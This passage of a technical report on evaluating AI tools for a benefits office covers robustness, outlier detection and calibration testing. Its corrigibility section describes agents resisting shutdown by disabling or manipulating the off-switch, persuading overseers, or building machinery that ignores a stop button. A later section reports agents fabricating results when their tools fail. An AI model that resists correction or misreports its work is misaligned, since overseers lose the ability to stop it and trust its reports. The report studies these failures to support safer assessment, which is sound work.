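The buyer has to decide which matters more. If staff use the scores to choose which files to read, calibration within groups is hard to give up, because without it the same score would mean different things for different groups. The office can still reduce wrongful refusals by collecting better evidence from the self-employed, such as a full year's accounts, which would make their scores more informative. This would also help with a problem that *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) identifies: groups that are harder to predict tend to get less extreme scores, so a procedure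 that selects the highest-scoring people tends to overlook them.

### When accepting correction pays

An engineer can program the benefits tool to stop when someone presses a button. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues observe in *Corrigibility* (2015) that the difficulty begins when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the button or persuading people not to press it. The theory concerns when an idealised agent, which always takes the action with the highest expected value, would not interfere with the button.

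*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game in which an agent is considering an action. The agent can take the action at once, switch itself off, or defer to a person who either allows the action or stops it. It aims to benefit that person but is unsure whether the action would do so.

Suppose the action brings a gain of 10 with probability 0.6 and a loss of 10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. A perfect overseer would allow the action only when it was beneficial, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the overseer makes the wrong choice at rate e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

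0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This exceeds 2 only when e is below 0.4. With equal gains and losses, an agent that favours acting will defer only if it expects the overseer to be wrong less often than it would be.

Poor calibration can therefore make an agent resist correction. Suppose the agent puts the probability of a gain at 95% when it is really 60%, and the overseer is wrong 10% of the time. The agent calculates that acting is worth 9 and deferring 8.5, so it acts. At the true probability, acting is worth 2 and deferring 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a more general model and add that an agent with too little confidence would be ineffective. They also note that deferring can be a mistake. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

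The incentive to defer depends on the agent having a good model of what people want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples in which a programmer's error in the reward function removes this incentive. Private information can also weaken it. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the agent and the person see different things, and even an agent that shares the person's goals may avoid shutdown. In the benefits office, for instance, an agent that had checked a tax record might discount an objection from a caseworker who had not seen it.

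Soares and colleagues try to make obedience part of the agent's goal. The agent should shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, without trying to prevent or cause the press. It should build the same behaviour into any agents it creates, and otherwise do its job. An agent that values shutdown too little has a reason to block the button, while one that values it too much has a reason to misbehave until somebody presses it.

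An obvious remedy is to compensate the agent for being shut down, so that shutdown is worth exactly as much to it as what it would expect to get if nobody pressed the button. One of two faults Soares and colleagues find in this remedy is that the agent would not make even a tiny sacrifice to ensure that the systems it builds can be shut down. On a building site, for example, it might write control software that keeps heavy machinery running after the button is pressed.

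The other fault appears in a bet on a coin that pays 10 for heads and nothing for tails. If the agent only watches, its expected value is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value given an unpressed button is 10. The compensation rule credits the agent with 10 whether or not the button is pressed, so it builds the arm.

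Some later proposals do better in theory. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) constructs goals that meet all these requirements except the one on newly created agents, which it addresses with an extension. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of separate goals is sufficient for corrigibility in a version of the off-switch game with private information. One of these goals penalises any first move that permanently removes later options.

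These proofs concern agents whose goals engineers can write down exactly. Engineers don't specify a language model's goals this way, so the proofs can't certify a product that runs on one, but they can still guide testing. The stop should work without the agent's cooperation, and it should also halt any programs or other agents it has started. Trials should include cases where the agent is confident and the person disagrees. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the problem relative to specified circumstances, because the desirable shutdown behaviour may depend on the situation. A contract could do the same, for example by stating whether an agent halfway through a batch of rent payments should finish it.

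### What a clean record can show

Without a proof, an assessor can put an upper bound on the plausible failure rate from the results of repeated trials. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If no failures occur, setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A bound of 1 failure in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 trials without a failure.

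The benefits office handles 40,000 claims a year, so a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean four failures a year. But checking 30,000 trial claims at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours. The office could more easily collect that many trials of something a computer can check, such as whether a reversal reaches the payment system.

The rule is familiar from medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial, and notes that it also applies to subgroups. If only 300 of the 30,000 clean claims came from self-employed people, the upper bound for them would be 1%, a hundred times the overall figure.

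Safety tests of language models are usually far too small to show that a model meets a limit of 1 harmful output in 10,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a test with no harmful outputs gives an upper bound on the harmful output rate of 0.57% if it has 520 prompts and 0.14% if it has 2,100. A model that produced harmful output once in every 1,000 prompts would have a 73% chance of producing none on StrongREJECT, a test with 313 prompts.

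A lower standard of proof needs fewer trials. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that 45 clean trials are enough to show a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence. A single failure sharply raises the number needed. To show a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, an assessor needs about 47,000 trials in total if one fails and about 63,000 if two fail. The assessor should decide before testing when trials can be added, because extra attempts raise the chance of a false pass. Retesting new versions of a system raises it in the same way.

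The trials also have to be independent and representative of real use. If an assessor runs 300 claims 100 times each, and the tool always treats the same claim the same way, the 30,000 results amount to only 300 trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) finds a related problem in AI developers' reports. One OpenAI result counts repeated attempts at a single task, while an Anthropic result counts tasks, each with up to 30 attempts. Neither count can simply replace n in the formula. A reported rate of 0% gives a buyer no bound unless the number of trials is also reported.

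Under a draft ISO/IEC standard (2025) on statistical tests of neural networks, a network would pass if its estimated probability of violating a robustness requirement is below a preset limit. The draft notes that such methods can explore inputs widely and find counterexamples, but are not "sound" as formal verification can be, because sampling can miss a failure. A buyer who adopts this approach should compare the limit with the upper confidence bound on the probability rather than the raw estimate, because the raw estimate is zero whenever a test finds no violations, even if the test was short.

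*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) presents a method for forecasting risk over many more uses than were tested. The method estimates how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, rather than only counting failures, and extrapolates from the queries with the highest probabilities. This could save a buyer thousands of trials, but it adds the assumption that the extreme values follow a particular statistical pattern. It also relies on future queries resembling those in the test, so the office would have to make a new forecast when claimants switched to photographs.

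## Laboratory tests of outlier handling

A test record with no failures puts an upper limit on a system's failure rate only for inputs like those tested. To measure how the system handles unusual inputs, a laboratory has to include them in its tests. Researchers degrade familiar inputs, collect inputs from another place or time, or add inputs that fit none of the system's categories. A system that processes proof of income, for example, should read a blurred payslip correctly and detect that a holiday photograph has no correct reading as proof of income.

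### Graded corruption

The first design follows ImageNet-C. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, motion blur and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five severities. The underlying photographs and their correct labels stay the same, so any extra errors come from the corruption.

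Fog hides more than a change in brightness does, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each model with AlexNet, an early neural network. For one kind of corruption, let Eₛ be the model's error rate at severity s and Aₛ be AlexNet's. The corruption error is

(E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅),

and the headline figure is the average over the 15 kinds, as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7, but it also made fewer errors on clean images (24% against AlexNet's 44%). A second measure, relative corruption error, subtracts the clean error rate from every term. Suppose corruption raises one network's errors from 24% to 61% and AlexNet's from 44% to 81%. The corruption error is 75, which looks like progress, but both networks lost 37 points and the relative error is 100. By the relative measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost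 no change in robustness from AlexNet to the ResNet networks.

Scores have improved since 2019. *CORE-STACK+* (2026), which trains a model to combine the outputs of other models, reports a mean corruption error 4.2 points below that of deep ensembles, a common method that averages the predictions of several networks. It uses 19 corruptions, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019. Accuracy on clean images is still a poor guide to robustness. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a test with 14 corruptions in which the two were only weakly correlated.

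The test covers only the listed corruptions, one at a time, while a real payslip may be creased, shadowed and out of focus at once. Developers can also train on the listed corruptions, which Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) cites evidence that such training does not carry over to other corruptions. A buyer can at least choose corruptions that suit the job. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) used a language model to choose corruptions for each field, such as artificial shadows for satellite images.

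Corruption error is a doubtful measure at level five, the highest severity. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out that level because the damage often hides the object. The best response to such an image is to decline to classify it, but corruption error gives no credit for declining.

### Another place or another time

Real changes in data are messier than artificial ones. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled *WILDS*, a collection of datasets that keep the task fixed but change where or when the data come from. In its wildlife set, no camera location appears in both the training and test data. In its satellite set, the training images come from 45 countries and the test images come from 17 others at later dates, according to *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025).

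Researchers choose measures that keep common cases from hiding rare ones. For wildlife, they usually report macro F1, which combines missed animals and false identifications into a score for each species, then averages those scores with equal weight. For satellite images, they report accuracy in the worst-performing group.

Progress depends heavily on the task. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) reports that a new training method raised accuracy in the worst group from 68% to 91% on a cancer detection set, but the wildlife score only from 31.3 to 32.7. A larger pre-trained model still needs adaptation. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found low scores on both the wildlife and the satellite sets before further training, and large gains after it. *WildIng* (2026) used a different pair of wildlife datasets. It found that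 a model developed on photographs from the Serengeti was right on 50% of one test set and 40% of a second, both from another region.

A fall in accuracy on such a test doesn't reveal its cause, because the animals, vegetation and cameras all change together. A good result is also hard to interpret, since the new place may happen to resemble the old one. Natali, Campagner and Cabitza, in *Answering the Call to Go Beyond Accuracy*, offer a tool that plots a medical system's performance at another site against the similarity of that site's data to the training data. Performance that holds up where the data differ most is stronger evidence of robustness. But their similarity score is a p-value, which also tends to fall as samples grow, so two large hospitals could look less alike than two small clinics that differ more.

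The benefits office could run this kind of test cheaply with decided claims from another district and from last winter. The test wouldn't cover next spring's change, because nobody has the documents for it yet.

### Foreign inputs

OpenOOD is the usual benchmark for foreign inputs. A detector gives every input a familiarity score and flags inputs that score below a threshold. Researchers keep the classifier and the ordinary images fixed and vary the set of foreign images. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) compared nearly 40 methods on ImageNet. The benchmark separates "near" outliers, which resemble the ordinary classes, from "far" ones, which differ more (Genç et al., 2026, *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*).

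The main measure, the false positive rate at 95%, is easy to misread because papers define it in two ways. Many count ordinary images as "positives", so a "false positive" is a missed outlier. The rate is then the share of outliers the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ordinary images. Other papers count outliers as positives and report the share of ordinary images the detector flags when it catches 95% of outliers. Lower is better in both cases, but a buyer needs to know which definition a supplier uses.

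Near outliers remain difficult. In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the method with the best average had a false positive rate of 15% on a far set of nature photographs but 70% on the hardest near set. Its rate on NINCO, another near set, was 42%. A detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) had a rate of 61% on NINCO, using a different model.

The hardest test of this kind uses ImageNet's own labelling mistakes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 validation images that ImageNet assigned to one of its 1,000 classes but that show something else, such as a tropical fish labelled as an electric ray. With 5% of ordinary images wrongly flagged, the best detector built on a conventional classifier missed 64% of these outliers, and the best detector that also compared images with written lists of lookalikes missed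 51%. On 14 older test sets, one strong classifier, paired with the best detector for each set, missed between 1% and 48% of the outliers.

When Rozumnyi and colleagues also gave the text-based detectors the correct names of the foreign objects, the best one missed only 6%. This supports the earlier advice to set a detection rate for each kind of outlier a buyer can name. It helps little with outliers the buyer doesn't anticipate. A mathematical result shows that no method can detect those in every case.

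Foreign sets can also contain mistakes. Rozumnyi and colleagues checked 2,597 images that an earlier review had left without a class and found that 962 of them showed an ordinary ImageNet class. A test that treated these images as foreign would wrongly penalize a detector for accepting them.

Standard tests also leave the ordinary images unchanged, so a detector could pass by flagging every picture that looks unusual. OpenOOD v1.5 includes a harder setting in which the ordinary images shift too. The office needs that setting because the tool has to accept an indoor photograph of a payslip and flag a photograph of a beach.

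### Alarms when outliers are rare

Detection benchmarks report outliers and ordinary inputs as separate percentages, which says nothing about how many alarms will be real. Suppose a detector catches 95% of outliers and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary cases, and 1 claim in 1,000 is an outlier. In a quarter, the benefits office receives 10,000 claims, of which 10 are outliers and 9,990 are ordinary. The detector raises

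0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 9,990 = 9.5 + 499.5 = 509 alarms.

Of about 510 alarms, fewer than 10 are real outliers, or about 1 in 54. Checking the alarms at ten minutes each takes 85 hours of staff time, or almost nine hours for every outlier found.

The detector is still useful, since a flagged claim is 19 times as likely to be an outlier as a claim picked at random. Some of the "false" alarms may also be ordinary claims that the tool would have got wrong. But a caseworker who finds one real outlier every seven working days may well start to dismiss alarms without reading them. The office can check for this by mixing a few known outliers into the claims.

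A stricter threshold reduces the work and misses more outliers. The table adds two invented settings for the same detector.

| Outliers caught | Ordinary claims flagged | Alarms per 10,000 claims | Real alarms | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 509 | 9.5 | 85 hours |
| 80% | 1% | 108 | 8 | 18 hours |
| 60% | 0.1% | 16 | 6 | 3 hours |

Moving from the strictest setting to the middle one adds about 8 hours for each extra outlier found, and moving from the middle to the loosest adds about 45. The office can therefore choose a threshold by weighing those hours against the consequences of missing an outlier, which might be a few minutes of correction or a tenant losing their home.

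A detector that does well at a 5% false-alarm rate may do badly at 0.1%, so a supplier's benchmark result at 5% isn't enough to choose one. Buyers should ask for the catch rate at the number of alarms their staff can review. Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 ordinary claims without an alarm, by the rule for clean records.

A second detector would cut the 509 alarms to 34, of which 9 would be real, if it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently. But both detectors may react to the same harmless oddity, such as an unusual font, so the office would have to test them together.

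Staffing for an average quarter also fails when the base rate changes. If a fifth of claims suddenly arrive in an unfamiliar format and the detector still catches 95% of them, it raises 2,300 alarms, which take 383 hours to handle. Most of these alarms are correct, so raising the threshold would mostly reduce the count by missing claims that should be flagged. The office needs a plan for such surges, such as borrowing staff or keeping existing payments running while claims wait.

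### Consistency of language models

A language model can also fail on an input it handled correctly earlier. Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a test for this, *Humanity's First Exam*, from questions that people find easy. They began with widely shared examples of elementary mistakes, grouped them under 23 abilities and wrote new questions for each. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and reviewers judged it simple, relatable and surprising for a model to fail.

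They then wrote four variants of each question, for example by renaming people or changing the layout of a picture, and kept only variants that made some model fail. This produced 315 complete families of five questions. They removed families if fewer than three of four people could answer the original question, then removed those with ambiguous wording or wrong answers. They dropped one variant from each of the 136 remaining families, which left four questions per family and 544 in total.

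The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The stricter measure requires a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly on each of four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers. On this measure the five averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

If failures were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would succeed 16 times in a row only 61% of the time. The real scores are higher because failures cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, roughly half the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every try, and the rest from questions that it sometimes answered correctly. Asking several times and taking the majority answer could reduce the second kind of failure but not the first. Using a model from another company may not help with the first kind either, since 15 of the 18 models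 failed the same variant in one family of questions.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Extra reasoning did little to reduce these errors. When Kelly and colleagues lowered the reasoning effort of one Gemini model, its consistency score fell by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic tasks but only 3 points on vision tasks. A supplier's longer "thinking" mode may therefore do little to improve a tool that reads photographed payslips.

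Kelly and colleagues selected questions that models fail, so the results don't estimate error rates in everyday use. People working without tools also made mistakes, answering 91% of the original questions in the final set correctly. Nobody tested whether they could do so repeatedly.

### Agents with failing tools

The files, databases and other software that an agent uses may fail partway through a task. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks on a real file system with working databases, and made a chosen tool fail in one of nine ways. The results include all 2,100 runs, even those in which the agent never used that tool or the fault changed nothing. Each run ended in a correct answer, an honest failure (the agent reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result) or a fabrication (the agent asserted something wrong or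 unsupported).

| Agent's model | Correct | Honest failure | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |

The kind of fault mattered more than the model. When a tool refused access, agents failed honestly in 78% of runs and fabricated in 15%. When it returned plausible but incomplete data, they fabricated in 38%. In one case, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of 32,000 when the correct figure was 48,750. These agents run on older or smaller models than the strongest of late 2026, so the rates may not apply to those stronger models. But even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27% of runs with incomplete data.

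Adding a second model that watched for problems, and code that compared the final answer with the tools' outputs, raised correct answers from 46% to 56% and cut fabrications from 17% to 11%. Such a check could catch an income figure that appears on no payslip, but it would be less likely to catch a total that was added correctly but included only half the payslips.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study, seems more reassuring. It measured robustness as accuracy with faults divided by accuracy without them, and most of its 15 models scored close to the maximum. Rewording the instructions reduced accuracy more than the faults did. The two studies used different faults, which may explain some of the contrast. The ratio also leaves out how an agent fails, so an agent that falls from 60% to 57% accuracy scores 0.95 whether it reports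 its failures honestly or invents results.

To fail honestly, an agent must first notice a problem, and agents often don't. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) removed or falsified information in agents' instructions, context and tool descriptions, or added irrelevant details. Ten models lost an average of 22% of their score on one benchmark and 26% on another. One model's written reasoning showed no sign of doubt in 27 of 30 failures.

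### Scoring graceful failure

Corso quotes the US standards agency NIST as wanting systems to "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary". A system can do this by abstaining (giving no answer), handing the case to a person, or moving to a safe state. An assessor has to test the handover or safe state, not just check that it is documented, as with the fallbacks that rating schemes grade.

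Many tests give no credit for failing gracefully. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) points out that current scoring gives an agent that correctly reports an unavailable tool and offers its best alternative the same low mark as one that simply fails to use its tools. A tool that always abstained would make no wrong decisions but would save no work, so a test should report wrong decisions together with coverage, here the share of cases that the system decides by itself. The table gives both figures for three invented versions of the benefits tool, with wrong decisions as a share of all claims of the same kind.

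| Version | Coverage, ordinary claims | Wrong, ordinary claims | Coverage, outliers | Wrong, outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never hands over | 100% | 5% | 100% | 60% |
| Hands over some | 90% | 2% | 40% | 15% |
| Hands over many | 60% | 1% | 10% | 3% |

With 10 outliers among 10,000 claims, the three versions make about 506, 201 and 100 wrong decisions and hand over 0, 1,005 and 4,005 claims. If caseworkers decide the claims handed to them correctly, the middle version is best when a wrong decision is as bad as 3 to 30 handovers, or roughly half an hour to five hours of staff time. Below that range it is better to let the tool decide every claim, and above it the cautious version is better.

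Outliers barely affect these totals. The version that never hands over gets 6 of the 10 wrong, but a supplier could improve the total as much by removing slightly more than 1% of the errors on ordinary claims as by correcting all 6. The outliers therefore need their own acceptance threshold. A contract could require coverage of at least 90% on ordinary claims and allow wrong decisions on at most 15% of test outliers. Even with 200 test outliers, a measured rate of 15% could reflect a true rate from 10% to 20%.

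The three outcomes that Kaynar and colleagues recorded for agents can be combined into a score, with one point for a correct answer, zero for an honest failure and minus k for a fabrication. An agent that always reported failure would score zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4, but its score falls below zero once k exceeds 3.3, while DeepSeek-V4's stays above zero until k reaches about 12. A k of 10 could be reasonable in a benefits office, where an invented income figure can stop someone's rent payment.

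## Laboratory tests of calibration

A tool that passes its doubtful cases to staff needs confidence scores that identify those cases. To test the scores, a laboratory records the stated confidence of each output and whether the output was correct. It then groups the outputs into bins of similar confidence and draws a reliability diagram, which plots the share of correct outputs in each bin against the bin's average confidence. If the system is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

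### Calibration error and the Brier score

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. For n outputs,

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) × |aₘ − cₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of outputs in band m, aₘ the share of them that were right, and cₘ their average confidence. The Brier score, (1/n) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)², needs no bands, because it averages the squared gap between each confidence pᵢ and its outcome yᵢ (1 if right, 0 if wrong).

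Suppose the benefits tool makes 1,000 decisions. It gives 600 of them a confidence of 0.9, and 480 of these are right. It gives the other 400 a confidence of 0.6, and 240 are right. Then

ECE = 0.6 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.06, and

Brier = (480 × 0.1² + 120 × 0.9² + 240 × 0.4² + 160 × 0.6²) / 1,000 = 0.198.

A second tool makes the same decisions but gives each one a confidence of 0.72. Since 720 of the 1,000 are right, its calibration error is 0. Its Brier score is 0.2016, slightly worse than the first tool's. Judged by calibration error alone, the second tool would look better, even though its scores are useless for telling right decisions from wrong ones.

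*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) gives the Brier score as uncertainty − resolution + reliability. Uncertainty depends only on how often the tool is right overall, and is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016 for both tools. Resolution measures how well a tool separates safer decisions from riskier ones, and lowers the first tool's score by 0.0096. Reliability is the penalty for miscalibration, and adds 0.006 to the first tool's score. If its supplier changed every 0.9 to 0.8, the penalty would be zero and the score would improve to 0.192.

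The Brier score isn't enough by itself either. A tool that was right 99% of the time but always gave 90% confidence would get an excellent score of 0.018, despite being nine percentage points underconfident. A calibration criterion therefore needs both a limit on calibration error and a second measure that useless confidence scores would fail.

AUROC could also serve as that second measure. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The first tool has an AUROC of 0.62 and the second 0.5, the value for random confidence scores. Like TÜV Austria's uncertainty tests, AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) treats it as a measure of ranking, not calibration.

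### Bands and sample size

Wide confidence bands can hide calibration errors. Suppose a tool gives 82% confidence to 500 decisions and is right on 92% of them, then gives 88% confidence to another 500 and is right on 78%. With a single band from 80% to 90%, average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. If the laboratory splits the band at 85%, the ECE is 0.10.

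Narrow bands contain fewer decisions, so chance produces larger gaps. Because ECE counts every gap as positive, these gaps add up instead of cancelling out. Suppose a perfectly calibrated tool's decisions fall evenly into ten narrow bands around 80% confidence. Its ECE would average about 7 percentage points with 200 decisions, 3 points with 1,000 and 1 point with 10,000. If a contract allowed an ECE of 2 points and the buyer tested 1,000 decisions, this tool would usually fail despite being perfectly calibrated.

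A laboratory can put the same number of outputs in each band of confidence scores, which makes the chance error roughly equal across bands. It can also report the signed average of confidence minus accuracy, because expected calibration error (ECE) does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Whatever the method, the parties should fix the bands and the sample size before the test.

For high-risk uses, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, suggest the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any confidence band. A band with very few predictions can determine this figure. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a model to estimate its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures. Only one conjecture fell in the top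 band. The model gave it a 90% chance and did not resolve it, so the maximum calibration error was 90 points.

### Recalibration

Guo and colleagues found that neural networks had become more accurate but worse calibrated. On a test with 100 image classes, a small five-layer network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but far too confident. Training adjusts a network to give the right answer a higher probability. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, further training can still raise its confidence, and the extra confidence is not justified on new images.

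Their most effective remedy, temperature scaling, adjusts a single number. A network computes a raw score zₖ for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities:

qₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

The temperature T is normally 1, but engineers can recalibrate the network by choosing the T that best fits a set of labelled examples outside the training data. A value above 1 lowers the network's confidence without changing which answer it ranks first, so accuracy stays the same. This method reduced the 110-layer network's ECE, measured with 15 bands, from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible method with about 10,000 adjustable numbers raised the ECE from 16.5% to 25.5% because it overfitted the small set of examples.

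A single temperature cannot correct every pattern of error. In the worked example, a T of about 1.58 correctly lowers the tool's 90% to 80%, but it also lowers 60% to 56%, which is slightly too low. Even so, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls temperature scaling the simplest and most effective way to recalibrate a trained model.

Guo and colleagues assumed that the examples used for recalibration came from the same source as the later test data. Ovadia and colleagues tested calibration when the test data differed. They tested image classifiers on images corrupted in 16 ways at five severities, and also tested models on corrupted data about online advertisements. Calibration of the image classifiers worsened as the corruption became more severe. The table gives ECE in percentage points across the corrupted versions of the data. Each ensemble had ten networks, while dropout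 averages repeated runs of one network with random parts switched off.

| Method | ImageNet photographs, median | ImageNet photographs, upper quartile | Online advertisements, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10.2 | 16.4 | 9.7 |
| Temperature scaling | 7.2 | 12.9 | 11.3 |
| Dropout | 4.3 | 10.9 | 8.5 |
| Ensemble | 3.2 | 5.3 | 10.0 |

Temperature scaling improved calibration on corrupted photographs, but much less than ensembles did, and it made calibration worse on the advertisements. Ensembles had the lowest median error on photographs but not on advertisements, so a buyer can't infer from the method alone that a system is well calibrated.

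Recalibration has a similar weakness in more recent language models. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, recalibrated small open models on one set of trivia questions and then kept only answers with confidence above a threshold. On a different set of questions, with a threshold of 75%, this method scored worse than simply telling the models to answer or say "I abstain". Conformal prediction also loses its guarantee after a shift in the data, and hospital risk scores can drift out of calibration. The benefits office would therefore need new labelled claims to recalibrate its tool after the switch to phone photographs.

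### Where a language model's confidence comes from

An image classifier produces a probability for each class, but a language model can phrase the same answer in many ways. Evaluators can use at least three methods to get a confidence score from a language model.

| Signal | How evaluators obtain it | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Multiply the probabilities of the words or word pieces in the answer | Depends on wording and length; many suppliers don't give customers access |
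| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a percentage | Changes with the wording of the request |
| Agreement | Ask the same question several times and compare the answers | Costs several runs; misses errors that the model repeats |

Token probabilities can understate a model's confidence when the same answer can be worded in several ways. A model might divide its probability among "£1,200", "1,200 pounds" and "£1,200 a month", so that none gets more than 50% even if the three together get 95%. Token probabilities can still rank answers well. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) reports AUROC values of 0.73 to 0.86 for the average log-probability of an answer, including for a model with a billion parameters.

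Agreement avoids the wording problem if the evaluator groups answers by meaning. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes one such method, semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread across meanings. The entropy is zero if ten answers all mean the same thing and 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings. But agreement gives high confidence to any mistake that a model repeats, and models failed some questions in Humanity's First Exam on every try.

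A model can be well calibrated on one confidence signal and badly on another, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want evaluators always to state which signal they test. Most users see only the text, so the stated percentage and any hedging matter more to them than the model's internal probabilities. The benefits office would learn little from a supplier's good result on token probabilities if its caseworkers saw only a sentence such as "I am 95% sure".

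Grading mistakes also distort the results. A grader that accepts only listed answers may mark a valid answer wrong, which makes a model look overconfident. On 240 of Moon's replies, a grader that relied on lists and fixed phrases agreed with human-checked labels 84% of the time, while a language model grader agreed 97% of the time.

### Training from human feedback

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text, and this training favours calibrated probabilities. As Kalai, Nachum and colleagues explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), if raising or lowering all of a model's high probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions, training can easily make that change, so a well-trained model should have little such error.

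A model that is calibrated at this stage can still make mistakes. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Birthdays follow no pattern that the model could learn.

Companies then train the model further, often on people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this stage and less well calibrated after it. Moon compared successive versions of four open models and found that training on preferred answers raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by 9 percentage points. The four models shared much of their training data and methods, so the figure may not hold for other models.

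The damage may be partly repairable. Moon cites earlier research in which models trained on human feedback looked miscalibrated until researchers adjusted a single temperature parameter. This suggests that the probabilities were still informative but on the wrong scale. A customer who lacks access to those probabilities but has enough labelled cases could instead replace each percentage the model states with the accuracy observed at that level.

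### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues attribute part of the problem to ordinary test scores. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who select models by these scores will tend to select models that guess.

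Kalai and colleagues propose that the instructions state a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. At a target of 75%, a model with a 60% chance of being right would lose an average of 0.6 points by answering. The score for agents that fabricate results works the same way, and its penalty of 10 corresponds to a target of about 91%.

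The proposal differs from older penalties by giving the model the rule with the question. No single penalty suits every use, since a wrong guess about a lift's weight limit is more serious than one about an acronym. A model given the rule can guess at the acronym and be cautious about the weight limit.

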